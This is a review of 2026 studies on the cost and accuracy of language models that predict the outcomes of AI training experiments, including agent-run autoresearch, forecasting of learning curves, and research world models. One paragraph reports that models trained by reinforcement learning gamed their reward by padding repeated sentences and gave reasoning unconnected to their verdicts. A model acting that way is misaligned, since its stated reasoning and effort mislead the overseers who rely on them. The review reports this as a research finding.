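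### What the published experiments cost

The cheapest well-known example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, March 2026), in which an AI agent tries to improve a small language-model training program overnight on one GPU. The agent edits a single file, trains for exactly five minutes, keeps the change if the model predicts text better, and repeats. Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour and 100 in a night. The real rate will be slightly lower because the five minutes exclude start-up time.

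Prime Intellect let two agents work for two weeks on a contest to train a 124-million-parameter model in as few steps as possible. The agents made about 10,000 runs using about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, or about 1.4 hours per run.

The Amazon-led corpus in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* contains 2,653 experimental records, which took 171,862 H100 GPU-hours. That is about 65 GPU-hours per record, and at $3 per GPU-hour the whole corpus would cost about $516,000. Reinforcement learning on code accounts for 35% of the hours but less than 6% of the records.

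| Type of run | GPU-hours per run | Runs for 10,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, five minutes | 0.08 | 120,000 |
| Prime Intellect's optimizer contest | 1.4 | 7,100 |
| Amazon-led corpus: tuning how a finished model runs | 16 | 625 |
| Amazon-led corpus: training a 100M-parameter model | 18 | 560 |
| Amazon-led corpus: average | 65 | 154 |
| Amazon-led corpus: reinforcement learning on code | 407 | 25 |

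Model size is a poor guide to how many GPU-hours a run takes. Three of the models in the Amazon-led corpus have about 150 million parameters each, but their runs averaged 20, 92 and 117 GPU-hours. The researchers ran each experiment only once. Repeating every experiment three times would have taken more than half a million GPU-hours.

Reinforcement learning needs far more results than this. Lin and colleagues consider a training process with 100 updates, each using 32 research situations with 8 proposals per situation, for a total of 25,600 proposals. They assume each proposal takes 45 GPU-hours to test, the time needed to train a 486-million-parameter model on 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Testing every proposal would take 1,152,000 GPU-hours and cost over $16 million, so they use a model's predictions as the reward for most proposals.

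That estimate depends heavily on the GPU price and the length of each experiment. Lin and colleagues price an hour on a B200, a newer and faster chip than the H100, at $14.21. Their own 300 initial experiments were also much shorter than 45 hours, averaging about 14 hours and $200 each. At that average, 25,600 proposals would cost about $5.1 million. If each ran for five minutes on an H100 at $3 an hour, all 25,600 would take about 2,130 GPU-hours and cost $6,400, and 64 GPUs could finish them in a day and a half. Rewarding a model with real results is affordable if the experiments are small enough.

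For very short runs, the agents' tokens may cost more than the GPU. Prime Intellect's agents used 23.9 billion tokens, or about 2.4 million per run, including text that the provider had cached from earlier requests. Even at $0.20 per million, the price that Lin and colleagues list for cached input to GPT-6 Sol, this comes to 48 cents per run, nearly twice the computing cost of a five-minute experiment. Making the experiments even shorter would therefore save little. Lin and colleagues leave the cost of proposing and building changes out of their totals.

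Predictions cost money too. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Claude Opus 5 reads a long history of experiments and predicts 16 results for about $6.30, or 39 cents per prediction. That is far less than the $127 cost of the median type of experiment in that corpus, but more than the 25 cents it costs to run a five-minute experiment. A smaller model or a shorter history would reduce the price, but predicting five-minute experiments would still save almost nothing in itself.

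### Why the cheapest answers may be the least useful

The shortest runs supply the most questions, but they differ most from the runs people care about. Karpathy notes that a fixed five-minute limit favours whatever model is best on a particular machine, and that results from different machines are not comparable. A faster chip gets through more text in five minutes, so a larger model might win on a fast machine and lose on a slower one.

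Counting training steps instead of minutes removes this problem, but in Prime Intellect's contest, which has no time limit, an optimizer that needs fewer steps can win even if each step takes much longer. Stopping runs early is also risky. Codex, one of the two agents, sometimes ended runs before the learning rate had finished falling, so the results might not match those of full runs.

Some changes also matter more in longer training. Lin and colleagues expect that letting the learning rate fall closer to zero will help more as the amount of training text grows. In their earlier experiments, this change helped in all 15 runs with one family of models and in 3 of 4 with another, but in only 1 of 8 with a third, whose learning rate already fell to zero. Thousands of short runs with a single family could teach a predictor a rule that fails on another family. It is therefore probably worth doing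 somewhat fewer runs in order to vary the model, the data and the length of training.

According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy says agents can work on any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient substitute such as training a smaller network. If an agent is only searching for improvements, they must rank in roughly the same order on the smaller network as on the large one. Training judgment depends less on this match, because a predictor might learn how the effect of a change varies with network size, provided its training data include more than one size.

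### Splitting a fixed budget

A laboratory with 10,000 GPU-hours could get about 25 results from reinforcement learning for code or 120,000 from five-minute runs. Twenty-five results are too few to train much of a predictor and barely enough to test one, since a measured accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The five-minute runs alone would give no evidence about whether the predictor works on anything larger.

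There is an exact answer to a simpler version of this problem. Suppose the laboratory only wants to estimate the average gain that a family of changes gives in large runs. It tests S changes in small runs and repeats L of them in large runs. Let ρ be the correlation between a change's gain in a small run and its gain in a large one. If the laboratory uses the small runs to correct the large-run average in the best linear way, the variance of its estimate is proportional to

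(1 − ρ²)/L + ρ²/S.

If a large run costs k times as much as a small one, the best ratio of small runs to large ones is

S/L = √(kρ² / (1 − ρ²)).

With k = 100 and ρ = 0.9, the laboratory should make about 21 small runs for every large one, and the small runs would take 17% of the budget. With ρ = 0.5, it should make about six, which would take 5%. In this problem, most of the budget goes to large runs even when small runs are quite informative.

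Training a predictor is a different task, and the best split could include a much larger share of small runs. A model may need thousands of examples before it learns anything general, and what it learns may apply to many families of changes. The number of later decisions also matters. Guo and colleagues estimate that across 30 compute-heavy tuning tasks, learning first from experiments that use less compute would cut total GPU-hours by a factor of 3.6 compared with starting each task afresh. They tested fewer than 30 tasks, so they extrapolated from the average GPU-hours per task. With only one compute-heavy task to tune, the initial experiments might use more GPU-hours than they save.

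None of these projects shows how best to split a budget, because none compares different splits of the same one. The closest evidence comes from changing how much data a model gets. For the task of choosing a mixture of training data, Guo and colleagues cut the set of cheaper experiments to about 20% and 40% of its full size. Their agent's choices in the expensive tests got steadily closer to the best available as the set grew, so adding cheap experiments was still helping. But they didn't test whether adding a few expensive experiments would have helped more.

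Lin and colleagues found that giving a model a small collection of experiment records can make its proposals worse. They gave GPT-6 Sol records of past experiments and asked it to propose changes to language models that write one token at a time. Without records, its proposals improved the score by an average of 0.0065 bits per byte. With 100 records, which cost about $20,000 to produce, they worsened the score by 0.0020. With 300 records, which cost $60,000, the average improvement was 0.0062, about the same as without records. Proposals from a weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, worsened the score by 0.0079 without records and improved it by 0.0040 with 300. These figures measure the quality of proposals, and a predictor might respond differently to the same records.

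A laboratory could first measure ρ itself by running the same 20 changes for five minutes and for 65 GPU-hours each. This would take about 1,300 GPU-hours, including less than two for the short runs. An estimate from 20 pairs would be rough, but it should be enough to tell a correlation near 0.9 from one near zero before the laboratory commits the rest of its budget.

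## What does training on past experiments teach a model to predict?

A laboratory with thousands of experimental records can put some of them in a model's prompt for each prediction, or it can train the model on all of them. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* puts records in the prompt and describes training on diverse records as a natural next step. Lin and colleagues trained only their proposer, not the model that predicted the gains. The evidence about training the predictor comes from a few other studies, nearly all from 2026.

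### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

In supervised training, the model reads the description of a finished experiment, and training raises the probability that it gives to the recorded answer. The penalty is log loss, −ln p. Suppose programs of a certain kind crash 70% of the time. A model that gives a crash the probability p has an expected penalty of

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.7. The penalty is therefore a proper scoring rule, and a model that answers in a single token learns to give realistic probabilities even though nobody asks it for any.

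In reinforcement learning, each attempt is a piece of reasoning that ends in a prediction, and the reward depends on how good the prediction was. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses this method on world events. Its model makes four attempts at each event, and each attempt's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose the event happens and the four attempts gave it 50%, 60%, 80% and 90%. The rewards are −0.69, −0.51, −0.22 and −0.11, with an average of −0.38. Subtracting that average from each reward gives the attempts weights of −0.31, −0.13, +0.16 and +0.28. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), supervised training adjusts the forecast itself, while reinforcement learning can also change the steps that lead to it.

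The two largest projects, *MLE-World* and *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, both used supervised training. *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of reinforcement learning on small experiments. It trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to predict how much faster a rewritten GPU kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on the chip) would run than a reference version. The model spread its probability over eight ranges of speedup. In one version of the training, it earned a point if its most likely range was correct. This made its confidence a worse guide to its errors, because it became sure of some predictions that were far off. Another version added a Brier score over all eight ranges, which solved that problem and cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 44 to about 34 percentage points.

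A gap of 34 points is still large. The version with the Brier score also ranked kernels slightly better, recovering 2.1 points more of the available speedup, but repeated tests of the untrained model varied by almost 4 points. In every version, the range the model rated most likely was further from the measured speedup than before training. So training mainly changed how confident the model was and did little to improve its best guess.

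*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* compares supervised training with reinforcement learning on the same data, about 10,600 pairs of published ideas. A pair counts as correct only if the model picks the winner in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.1% after supervised training that gave it only the winner of each pair. Four versions trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering scored between 69% and 73%, and GPT-5, without any of this training, scored 61.1%.

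On pairs from outside language processing, the best of those four versions scored slightly higher than the supervised one (49.1% against 45.7%). It also scored higher on a test set from Wen and colleagues (67.5% against 63.4%). But this compares one supervised model with the best of four, and two of the others scored below 63.4% on the second set, so it's too early to say that reinforcement learning teaches something more general.

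The models' written reasoning is weak evidence of what they learned. One version stopped writing reasoning partway through training. When the researchers penalized short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before giving its verdict. Another version called one idea better because it was more recent, even when neither description contained a date. A third wrote coherent arguments, but the reward depended only on the format and the final answer, so training didn't require the model to base its predictions on those arguments.

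### Predicting what a program will print

*MLE-World* (October 2026) starts from Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters. The model reads a program, the list of installed software packages with their versions, an overview of the data files, and the time limit. It then predicts four things in a fixed order:

- the type of error, from 82 classes that include "no error"
- the text the program prints
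- the validation score
- whether the program writes a file that the competition can grade

AI agents wrote the 497,056 training programs while attempting 17 Kaggle competitions. The researchers kept the failures because an agent searching for a solution writes many broken programs and has to identify them. About 52% of the programs crashed, 7% ran out of time and 41% finished cleanly. Training took 43 hours on eight H200 GPUs, or about 340 GPU-hours.

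The test used 1,700 new programs, 100 from each competition. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the best of the larger models that the researchers prompted but did not train. The last column shows the copying check described earlier.

| Prediction | MLE-World | Best prompted model | Copying the nearest record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed output agrees with the real output | 77.9% | 41.1% | 28.0% |
| Type of error correct | 86.4% | 57.2% | 41.1% |
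| Score within 5% of the real one | 78.1% | 18.6% | 55.6% |

The test programs are new, but they all come from the 17 competitions that supplied the training programs. This overlap matters most for the score predictions. Always guessing the median score of past programs from the same competition and stage of work, without looking at the program itself, would be within 5% of the real score 55.2% of the time. The trained model had seen the results of more than 15,000 programs from each competition, while DeepSeek had seen none of them. Much of the gap between the trained model's 78.1% and DeepSeek's 18.6% therefore comes from familiarity with the competitions. The trained model's lead of about 23 percentage points over the median guess is a better measure of what it learned about how a program's code affects its score, and it is still large.

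Familiarity with the competition explains less of the model's accuracy at predicting printed output. A one-line difference can cause a completely different error, so copying a similar program's record rarely gives the right text. The model did worst on programs that timed out, predicting their output correctly in 46% of cases, compared with 87% for clean runs and 76% for crashes. To predict a timeout, it has to estimate the running time from the size of the network, the amount of data and the number of passes over it.

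The researchers also tested the model on 300 programs from three competitions left out of training. Its agreement on printed output fell to 53.3%, against 42.1% for DeepSeek, so its lead shrank from 37 points to 11. DeepSeek was slightly better on the type of error (63.7% against 60.3%). Most of these programs fail, so the results are mainly evidence that the model can recognise common coding mistakes in a new competition. They provide little evidence about whether it can predict how well a working program will do there.

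The model's confidence was useful for deciding which programs to run. The model predicts the type of error first, as a single token, so the probability of that token measures its confidence. An agent can then act on the prediction when confidence is high and run the program when it is low. The confidence threshold was 50% for programs predicted to succeed. It was higher for predicted failures, at 56% or 83% depending on the search method, because running a broken program to check usually takes only seconds. The agent always ran a program whose predicted score was the best so far, and never ran one that was predicted to time out.

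This rule cut the time spent running programs by 30–40%, with solutions of about the same quality. In a separate test with one search method, it used 19% less running time than skipping programs at random and got a similar result, so the confidence helps identify which runs an agent can skip.

### Reading the first fifth of a training run

*MLE-World* makes its predictions before anything has run. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (November 2026) instead tests the skill researchers use when they decide from a run's early results whether to let it finish. Its benchmark, TEA LEAVES, contains 682 real runs, made up of 150 each of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the 232 community runs mentioned earlier. The predictor sees the first 20% of a run's curve, the settings, a description and excerpts of the code, and predicts the curve from 30% of the run to the end.

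Errors in a loss and errors in a reward are in different units, so the researchers compare each forecast with a naive one that repeats the last observed value. If MAE(r) is the forecaster's average absolute error on run r, and MAE₀(r) is the naive forecast's average error on the same run, the skill score is

S = 1 − geometric mean of MAE(r) / MAE₀(r).

They average within each group of runs from the same source and stage of training, then across groups. Suppose the loss is 3.0 at the 20% mark, and the naive forecast, which repeats that number for the rest of the run, is off by 0.40 on average. A forecaster that is off by 0.10 has an error ratio of 0.25 and a skill of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A perfect forecast scores 1 and the naive forecast scores 0. A skill of −0.64 means the errors are typically 64% larger than the naive forecast's.

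Loss curves are fairly easy to predict, and most of what a forecaster needs is already in the curve's shape. LC-PFN, a network trained on artificial learning curves and given only the numbers, scores 0.66 on pretraining runs. Claude Opus 5, which is also given the settings, description and code, scores 0.70. On fine-tuning, the best language models score about 0.65, against 0.55 for LC-PFN. But adding the settings, description and code to the curve lowered Opus 5's skill on fine-tuning by 0.19.

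Reward curves are much harder to predict. In reinforcement learning, the curve usually shows the average reward for the model's own attempts, which jumps around from step to step and may climb, level off or collapse. The skill scores on these curves are 0.13 for LC-PFN, 0.35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.43 for Opus 5. About a third of Opus 5's lead over LC-PFN comes from information about the experiment, since its skill is 0.33 when it is given only the curve.

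A model that forecasts fine-tuning losses well may still forecast reinforcement learning rewards badly. Gemini 3.1 Pro matches GPT-5.6 Sol on losses, but scores −0.15 on rewards because it predicts that they will keep rising. In 49% of cases its central forecast was outside the range of values the run ever reached, compared with 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it harder to save money by training only on fine-tuning runs, because reinforcement learning on code was the most expensive kind of run in the Amazon-led corpus.

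Failures are even harder to predict. The researchers matched each of 100 runs that eventually failed with two healthy ones. When the failure was 2% of the planned run away, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the failing run as riskier in 73% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. With a lead of 10%, this fell to between 61% and 67%. In a more realistic test, each model checked the runs at several points and could raise one false alarm for every five healthy runs. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 36% of the failures and Opus 5 caught 29%, while a simple statistical model using only features of the curves caught 41%. Random alarms would have caught about 20%. The warning signs may be in something the logs leave out, such as the model's outputs or the training data.

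Every method also did worse on the community runs, where Opus 5 scored 0.31 and LC-PFN 0.07. The main reason seems to be sparse logging. The forecaster saw each stretch of the curve as one number, and a stretch had a median of 7 recorded points in the community runs, compared with 59 in the curated sets. When the researchers thinned out the curated curves and added similar noise, even the best smooth curve fitted in hindsight got worse, by almost as much as the difference between the two sets. Anyone who runs experiments to make questions can easily avoid this by recording results more often.

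### Small readers trained on public logs

The researchers then trained their own forecasters, which they call readers, from Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Training the smaller reader on the first pool of 918 public runs took about 1.2 GPU-hours. The form of the answer made a big difference to accuracy. On one group of fine-tuning runs, a reader trained to write the future loss directly had an average error of 0.087, while one trained to write the ratio of the future loss to the last observed loss had an error of 0.035.

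The table compares the readers with models without this training. The reward column covers only the 96 reinforcement-learning runs used to test the readers, so its figures differ slightly from those above.

| Predictor | Pretraining loss | Fine-tuning loss | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| LC-PFN (curve only) | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
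| 2B reader, 918 runs | 0.69 | 0.61 | −0.33 |
| 9B reader, 918 runs | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| 9B reader, 8,727 runs | 0.71 | 0.68 | −0.64 |
| 9B reader with descriptions, 8,727 runs | 0.73 | 0.71 | −0.32 |

Training on public runs made small models about as good as the best large ones at predicting loss curves. Before training, the 2B model scored 0.58 on pretraining and 0.18 on fine-tuning. The researchers chose the training recipe after seeing test scores, so the best check is a set of 129 later runs from new owners. On those runs, the trained 2B model scored 0.72, compared with 0.74 for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.64 for LC-PFN. However, a collection of decision trees trained on past runs scored 0.76 without reading any text. Loss curves therefore seem to follow numerical patterns that a model can learn from a modest number of examples, even without understanding the experiments.

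No reader in the table beats the naive forecast on rewards, and the 9B reader's score falls from −0.08 to −0.64 as the training pool grows. The mix of runs also changed. Reinforcement-learning runs made up 40% of the small pool and only about 8% of the large one, because nearly all the added runs were pretraining. Training still lasted 1,000 updates, so the reader probably saw fewer reward curves when it trained on the larger pool. The 2B reader, trained the same way on the same pools, did not get worse (−0.33 with the small pool and −0.27 with the large one). A more likely explanation than pool size is that what a model learns from loss curves doesn't help it predict rewards, and that a reader can lose some of its skill on rewards if it trains mostly on losses.

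Results from a later reader fit this explanation. The researchers trained a 2B model on 8,691 runs, including 1,349 of reinforcement learning, and showed it four times as many examples. On a separate panel of 350 runs, it scored 0.53 overall and 0.22 on rewards, while LC-PFN scored 0.37 and −0.09. Comparing the 0.22 with the −0.64 in the table overstates the improvement on rewards, because this panel seems to be easier. The earlier recipe, retrained for the panel, scored between 0.05 and 0.12 on its rewards. The researchers used the panel to compare recipes and have not tried the new reader on the original test sets, so its lead may be partly luck. Even so, the results suggest that a model can learn to predict rewards to some extent.

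### Familiar settings or general knowledge?

A trained predictor may do well because it has learned what usually happens in a setting it has seen many times, or because it has learned how training works in general. The second would be far more useful for judging new experiments.

One way to tell them apart is to remove the familiar setting from the training data. Researchers often launch runs in sweeps, groups of runs that differ only in a few settings such as the learning rate. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* retrained NCPL, an existing predictor that reads a run's numerical settings and the start of its curve. NCPL scored 0.79 on loss curves when its training data included other runs from the test run's sweep, and 0.28 when it did not. Some of the drop is chance, because NCPL's results vary a lot between repeated trainings on the same data, but the average score without the sweep is still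 only about 0.37.

A much simpler method shows the same thing. It finds the five past runs with the most similar early curves and averages what happened next. Without any knowledge of machine learning, this method scored an almost perfect 0.98 on 100 fine-tuning runs from one sweep when it could use other runs from that sweep.

Even large models use the text partly to recognise a familiar type of run. On 100 questions, the researchers replaced the settings, description and code with those of another run from the same source. The forecasts of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna were about as accurate as before, with errors changing by 3% or less on average. The models seem to have learned little from the text about the particular run.

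There is also good evidence of general knowledge. In another test, models had to match two curves to two sets of settings from the same sweep. The five best models were right 82–86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But matches derived from the forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 made from the first 20% of a run were no better than chance. The models can recognise the effect of a setting when they see both finished curves, but they don't reliably use that knowledge when they forecast.

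The researchers also trained 72 new runs of a 124-million-parameter language model. In half of them, a code change froze the embeddings (the part of the network that turns tokens into numbers) from step 150. The forecaster saw only the first 20% of each training curve, which ended before step 150, so it had to predict the effect from a description of the change. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs that differed in this way, while picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the final loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116.

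The 36 correct answers amount to one, because they all concern the same code change under different settings and random seeds. Knowing that stopping training on part of a network usually hurts would be enough to get them all right. Predicting the size of the effect so closely is more impressive, but it is a single number. When the runs differed instead in how long the learning rate took to fall at the end, Opus 5 was right on 73% of 33 pairs.

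Neither large model was specially trained on logged runs, so both must have picked up this knowledge in their ordinary training. A small model trained on experimental records may not learn the same thing. It clearly does learn regularities of familiar settings, such as the usual score in a competition or the common shape of the curves in a sweep. It also learns some things that carry over to new settings, including common coding mistakes and the general course of a loss curve. A predictor trained this way should be most useful for predicting the result of the next variation in a long series of experiments, and less useful for the first experiment in a new series, where good judgment matters more.

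## Does the skill carry over to other small experiments?

Suppose a predictor has learned from the recorded results of 300 changes to one small language model. Its easiest task is to predict what the next change to the same model will do. Predicting how a change will affect a different small model, with its own architecture and training recipe, is harder. Predicting results in another kind of research, such as reinforcement learning on code, is harder still. A predictor can succeed at the first task and fail at the others. Predicting much larger runs is a separate problem.

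*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (October 2026) tests both new changes and new models. A research world model is a language model that predicts the results of AI experiments instead of running them. Five of the study's nine research settings involve training small language models, of roughly 100 to 190 million parameters, from scratch. The other four involve a diffusion language model (which fills in text by gradually removing noise); training a model on its own solutions to improve its mathematics; reinforcement learning on code; and tuning how fast a finished model runs.

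Claude Opus 5 predicted the gain from each change with no experimental records, with records from the same setting, and with records from other settings. The researchers put the records in the prompt rather than training the model on them, so the results show how far knowledge from old experiments can be reused, but not whether training would produce a lasting skill.

### New changes in a known setting

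For five of the nine settings, the researchers tested records from that same setting. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains. The nearest-match method finds the most similar past changes and predicts their median gain.

| Setting | Records | Test changes | Opus 5, no records | Nearest match | Opus 5, with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model (OLMo3-100M) | 320 | 160 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
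| Diffusion language model | 536 | 125 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics training | 180 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning on code | 34 | 115 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Speed of a finished model | 457 | 98 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

On average, records raised Opus 5's rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. If predicted and actual gains follow a bell curve, Opus 5 ordered about 79% of pairs correctly with records and about 68% without them. Even 34 records helped with reinforcement learning on code, where a run costs far more than in the other settings.

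On OLMo3-100M, the nearest-match method did better than Opus 5 without records, so many test changes must have been easy to predict from similar ones in the records. But Opus 5 with records did better still, and it also beat a linear formula fitted to the same records in all five settings, so it evidently uses more from the records than the results of the closest matches.

For changes to OLMo3-100M, having records mattered more than having a better model. Across 13 language models, rank correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the worst model with records did better than the best one without. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort improved it to 0.89.

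A good overall ranking can still miss the best change, so the researchers also measured regret. Opus 5 picked three changes from each group of 16, and regret is how far the best of the three fell short of the best of the 16. Records from the same setting cut regret by an average of 58%. For reinforcement learning on code, regret was 4.16 percentage points of benchmark score with random choices, 2.20 for Opus 5 without records and 0.83 with them. The advantage over simple methods was less consistent on this measure. When the goal was to speed up a finished model, regret was 1.62 tokens per second for the nearest-match method and 2.53 for Opus 5 with records.

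Knowledge stored in a model's weights also carries over to new changes in a known setting. *MLE-World* predicted the results of new programs for familiar competitions much better than copying or using typical scores would. This kind of transfer is the best established, and it is already useful to a laboratory that runs long series of similar experiments, but it doesn't require the predictor to understand why a change works.

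### A new setting of similar size

To test transfer between settings, the researchers used each of the five small language models in turn as the target. Opus 5 read 244 records from the other four and predicted the gains from 71 changes to the target. None of the records covered those 71 changes or near-copies of them, in any setting.

| Target model | No records | Records from the other four | Difference (95% interval) | Nearest match |
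|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.02 to 0.28 | 0.56 |
| OLMo3-190M | 0.72 | 0.78 | −0.07 to 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.002 to 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Marin | 0.42 | 0.50 | −0.05 to 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Nanochat | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.04 to 0.27 | −0.17 |

The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Under the same bell-curve assumption, that means Opus 5 puts 77% of pairs in the right order instead of 72%. All five correlations rose, though the intervals for OLMo3-190M and Marin include zero. Predictions of the size of the gain improved less, as the average error fell by only about 7% and grew on OLMo3-190M. Records from other models seem to help Opus 5 rank changes more than they help it predict the size of the gains.

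Records from other settings can mislead a predictor, as they did for one change to nanochat. Nanochat's reference run already uses Muon, an optimizer that many other training recipes lack. For one variant of Muon, the nearest-match method found similar changes in the other settings, most of which had improved the score. It predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte, but the variant made the model worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, predicted that it would be worse by 0.035. Switching to Muon can greatly improve a model that lacks it, but altering a version that already works well can do harm. A predictor therefore has to compare the starting points as well as the changes.

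Opus 5 seems able to make that comparison much of the time. With the same records, its rank correlation on Nanochat was 0.71, while the nearest-match method's was negative. This advantage is probably the best reason to use a language model for the task, since a simple method takes much less compute and often works well within one setting.

Records from other models also led to better choices. Regret averaged 0.0111 bits per byte for random choices, 0.0025 for Opus 5 without records and 0.0012 for Opus 5 with them. Opus 5's general knowledge therefore removed about 77% of the regret of random choices. The records removed another 12%, which was 52% of the regret that remained.

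The 78% cut in regret on Qwen3 is small in absolute terms, from 0.00094 to 0.00021 bits per byte. That drop is well within the variation between repeated runs of the Qwen3 reference, which had a standard deviation of about 0.005. The nearest-match method did nearly as well, with a regret of 0.00035. Each change had only one run, so the "best" candidate in a group may have come out ahead by chance.

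Marin was the exception. Records raised the rank correlation slightly, but regret rose from 0.00074 to 0.00079. Opus 5 was already choosing well without records, so there was little left to gain. The low rank correlation is harder to explain. Seed noise is an unlikely cause, since repeated reference runs varied less on Marin than on any of the other four models.

The researchers then simulated a longer project on OLMo3-100M. In each of eight rounds, Opus 5 chose three of 16 new changes to test, for a total of 24 tests. It saw the results of its earlier choices, so it learned during the project even when it started without records. Compared with starting without records, starting with 244 from OLMo3-100M raised the best gain found by 15.8%, and starting with 244 from the other four models raised it by 11.6%. These are averages over five simulations that drew on the same pool of 231 changes,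 so the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance.

The 24-experiment budget did not include the compute used to make the records. Assuming each of the other four models supplied an equal share, their 244 records took about 16,500 GPU-hours, compared with about 430 for the 24 chosen experiments. That is too much compute to use just to find a slightly better change to OLMo3-100M. The records make sense to use if they already exist or will inform dozens of later projects.

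There is less evidence that a trained skill carries over to new settings. On the three competitions that *MLE-World* left out of training, its lead in predicting printed output was much smaller than on familiar ones. It still predicted 45% of the available scores to within 5%, compared with 21% for the larger DeepSeek model, but these percentages seem to come from only about 47 programs. *MLE-World* suggests that new competitions reuse familiar operations, such as loading images and adapting a pretrained network, but it did not test this by removing related competitions from training.

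Lin and colleagues have stronger evidence, but for proposing changes. They trained a proposer without experiments from the Qwen3 family, then tested its ideas on Qwen3 models. Its proposals improved the score by 0.054 bits per byte on average, compared with 0.004 before training and 0.020 for GPT-6 Sol. The trained proposer did better than GPT-6 Sol in only 62.5% of the research situations, so a few large successes probably account for much of the difference. Still, some of what the proposer learned carried over to a new family of models.

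Records from other families did much less for proposals when they were only in the prompt. They raised GPT-6 Sol's average gain from 0.020 to 0.022 and slightly lowered the untrained proposer's. Records that help a model rank a given list of ideas, as they did for Opus 5, don't necessarily help a model write its own. A given list includes bad ideas that records can help rule out, and a strong model may never have proposed many of them.

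### Predictors trained on published results

Predictors trained on papers cover a far wider range of ideas than the 71 changes to a small language model. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and gave it summaries of earlier research. It picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 later pairs. Without the training, it scored about 51%, even with the summaries.

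Some of that rise may come from the model answering more consistently, because an untrained model could lose many points by favouring whichever idea came first. Training the older GPT-3.5 on the same pairs raised its score only from 45% to 54%, so the data don't contain an easy shortcut that any model can learn.

Wen and colleagues also compared the system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs about language models. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%). Using only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, raised the score to 60.0%. The system was right on 29 pairs (64.4%). This is encouraging, but 45 pairs are too few to measure the system's advantage precisely. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each judgment, far less than they might spend before committing to a project.

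The test on unpublished ideas is closest to how a laboratory would use such a predictor. The 35 ideas were new ways of prompting language models, about half from an AI system and the rest from human experts. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. After dropping ties, Wen and colleagues had 33 comparisons between a new idea and its baseline, and the predictor got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

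*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks. The small model with supervised training was right on 77.1% of pairs overall, slightly more than the versions trained by reinforcement learning. It was right on 71% of the pairs with the smallest differences in scores and about 85% of the rest. Mule and colleagues left out pairs with even closer scores, so a laboratory choosing between similar proposals should expect lower accuracy.

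### Why published results are a biased sample

Researchers are more likely to publish an idea that worked. If s is the chance that a successful idea gets published and f is the chance for a failed one, then

odds of success among published ideas = true odds × s/f.

Suppose researchers try 100 ideas, of which 20 work, and they publish 15 of the successes and 6 of the failures. The published success rate is 15/21, or 71%, although the true rate is 20%. A predictor that learned the published rate and applied it to new ideas would have an expected Brier score of about 0.42, compared with 0.16 for one that always answered 20%.

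Selective publication can also make strange ideas look more promising than they are, because a strange idea may need a more impressive result to get published than a conventional one does. Training on more published papers would not correct this, because the failures would still be missing.

Asking which of two ideas is better avoids part of the problem, since the predictor does not need to know the overall success rate. But these comparisons are biased too. Wen and colleagues drew both ideas in each pair from the same paper, and often one idea was the authors' own method and the other a baseline. Authors have a reason to tune their own method more carefully, and they describe it in more detail. Wen and colleagues corrected for the difference in detail by going back to the paper that introduced each baseline, but could not correct for the difference in tuning.

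The newer idea wins in 57% of Mule and colleagues' leaderboard training pairs, and the older one wins in 18%. In the other 25%, both ideas are from the same year. The newer ideas' advantage partly reflects real progress, but a new method that fails to beat the old ones is also less likely to appear on a leaderboard. The descriptions leave out dates, though a model can often guess a method's age from the techniques it uses.

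Mule and colleagues describe their models as robust to such shortcuts, but judging by their detailed results, the models seem to depend partly on the ideas' ages. The supervised model was right on 85% of test pairs when the newer idea won and 70% when the older one did. On pairs from different years, it was right about 81% of the time, while always choosing the newer idea would be right 72% of the time. On pairs from the same year, where that rule is useless, the model scored 65%, which is probably a better guide to its value in a laboratory, where all the proposals are new. Wen and colleagues' system seems to depend less on age, since its accuracy was similar whether the newer or older idea won.

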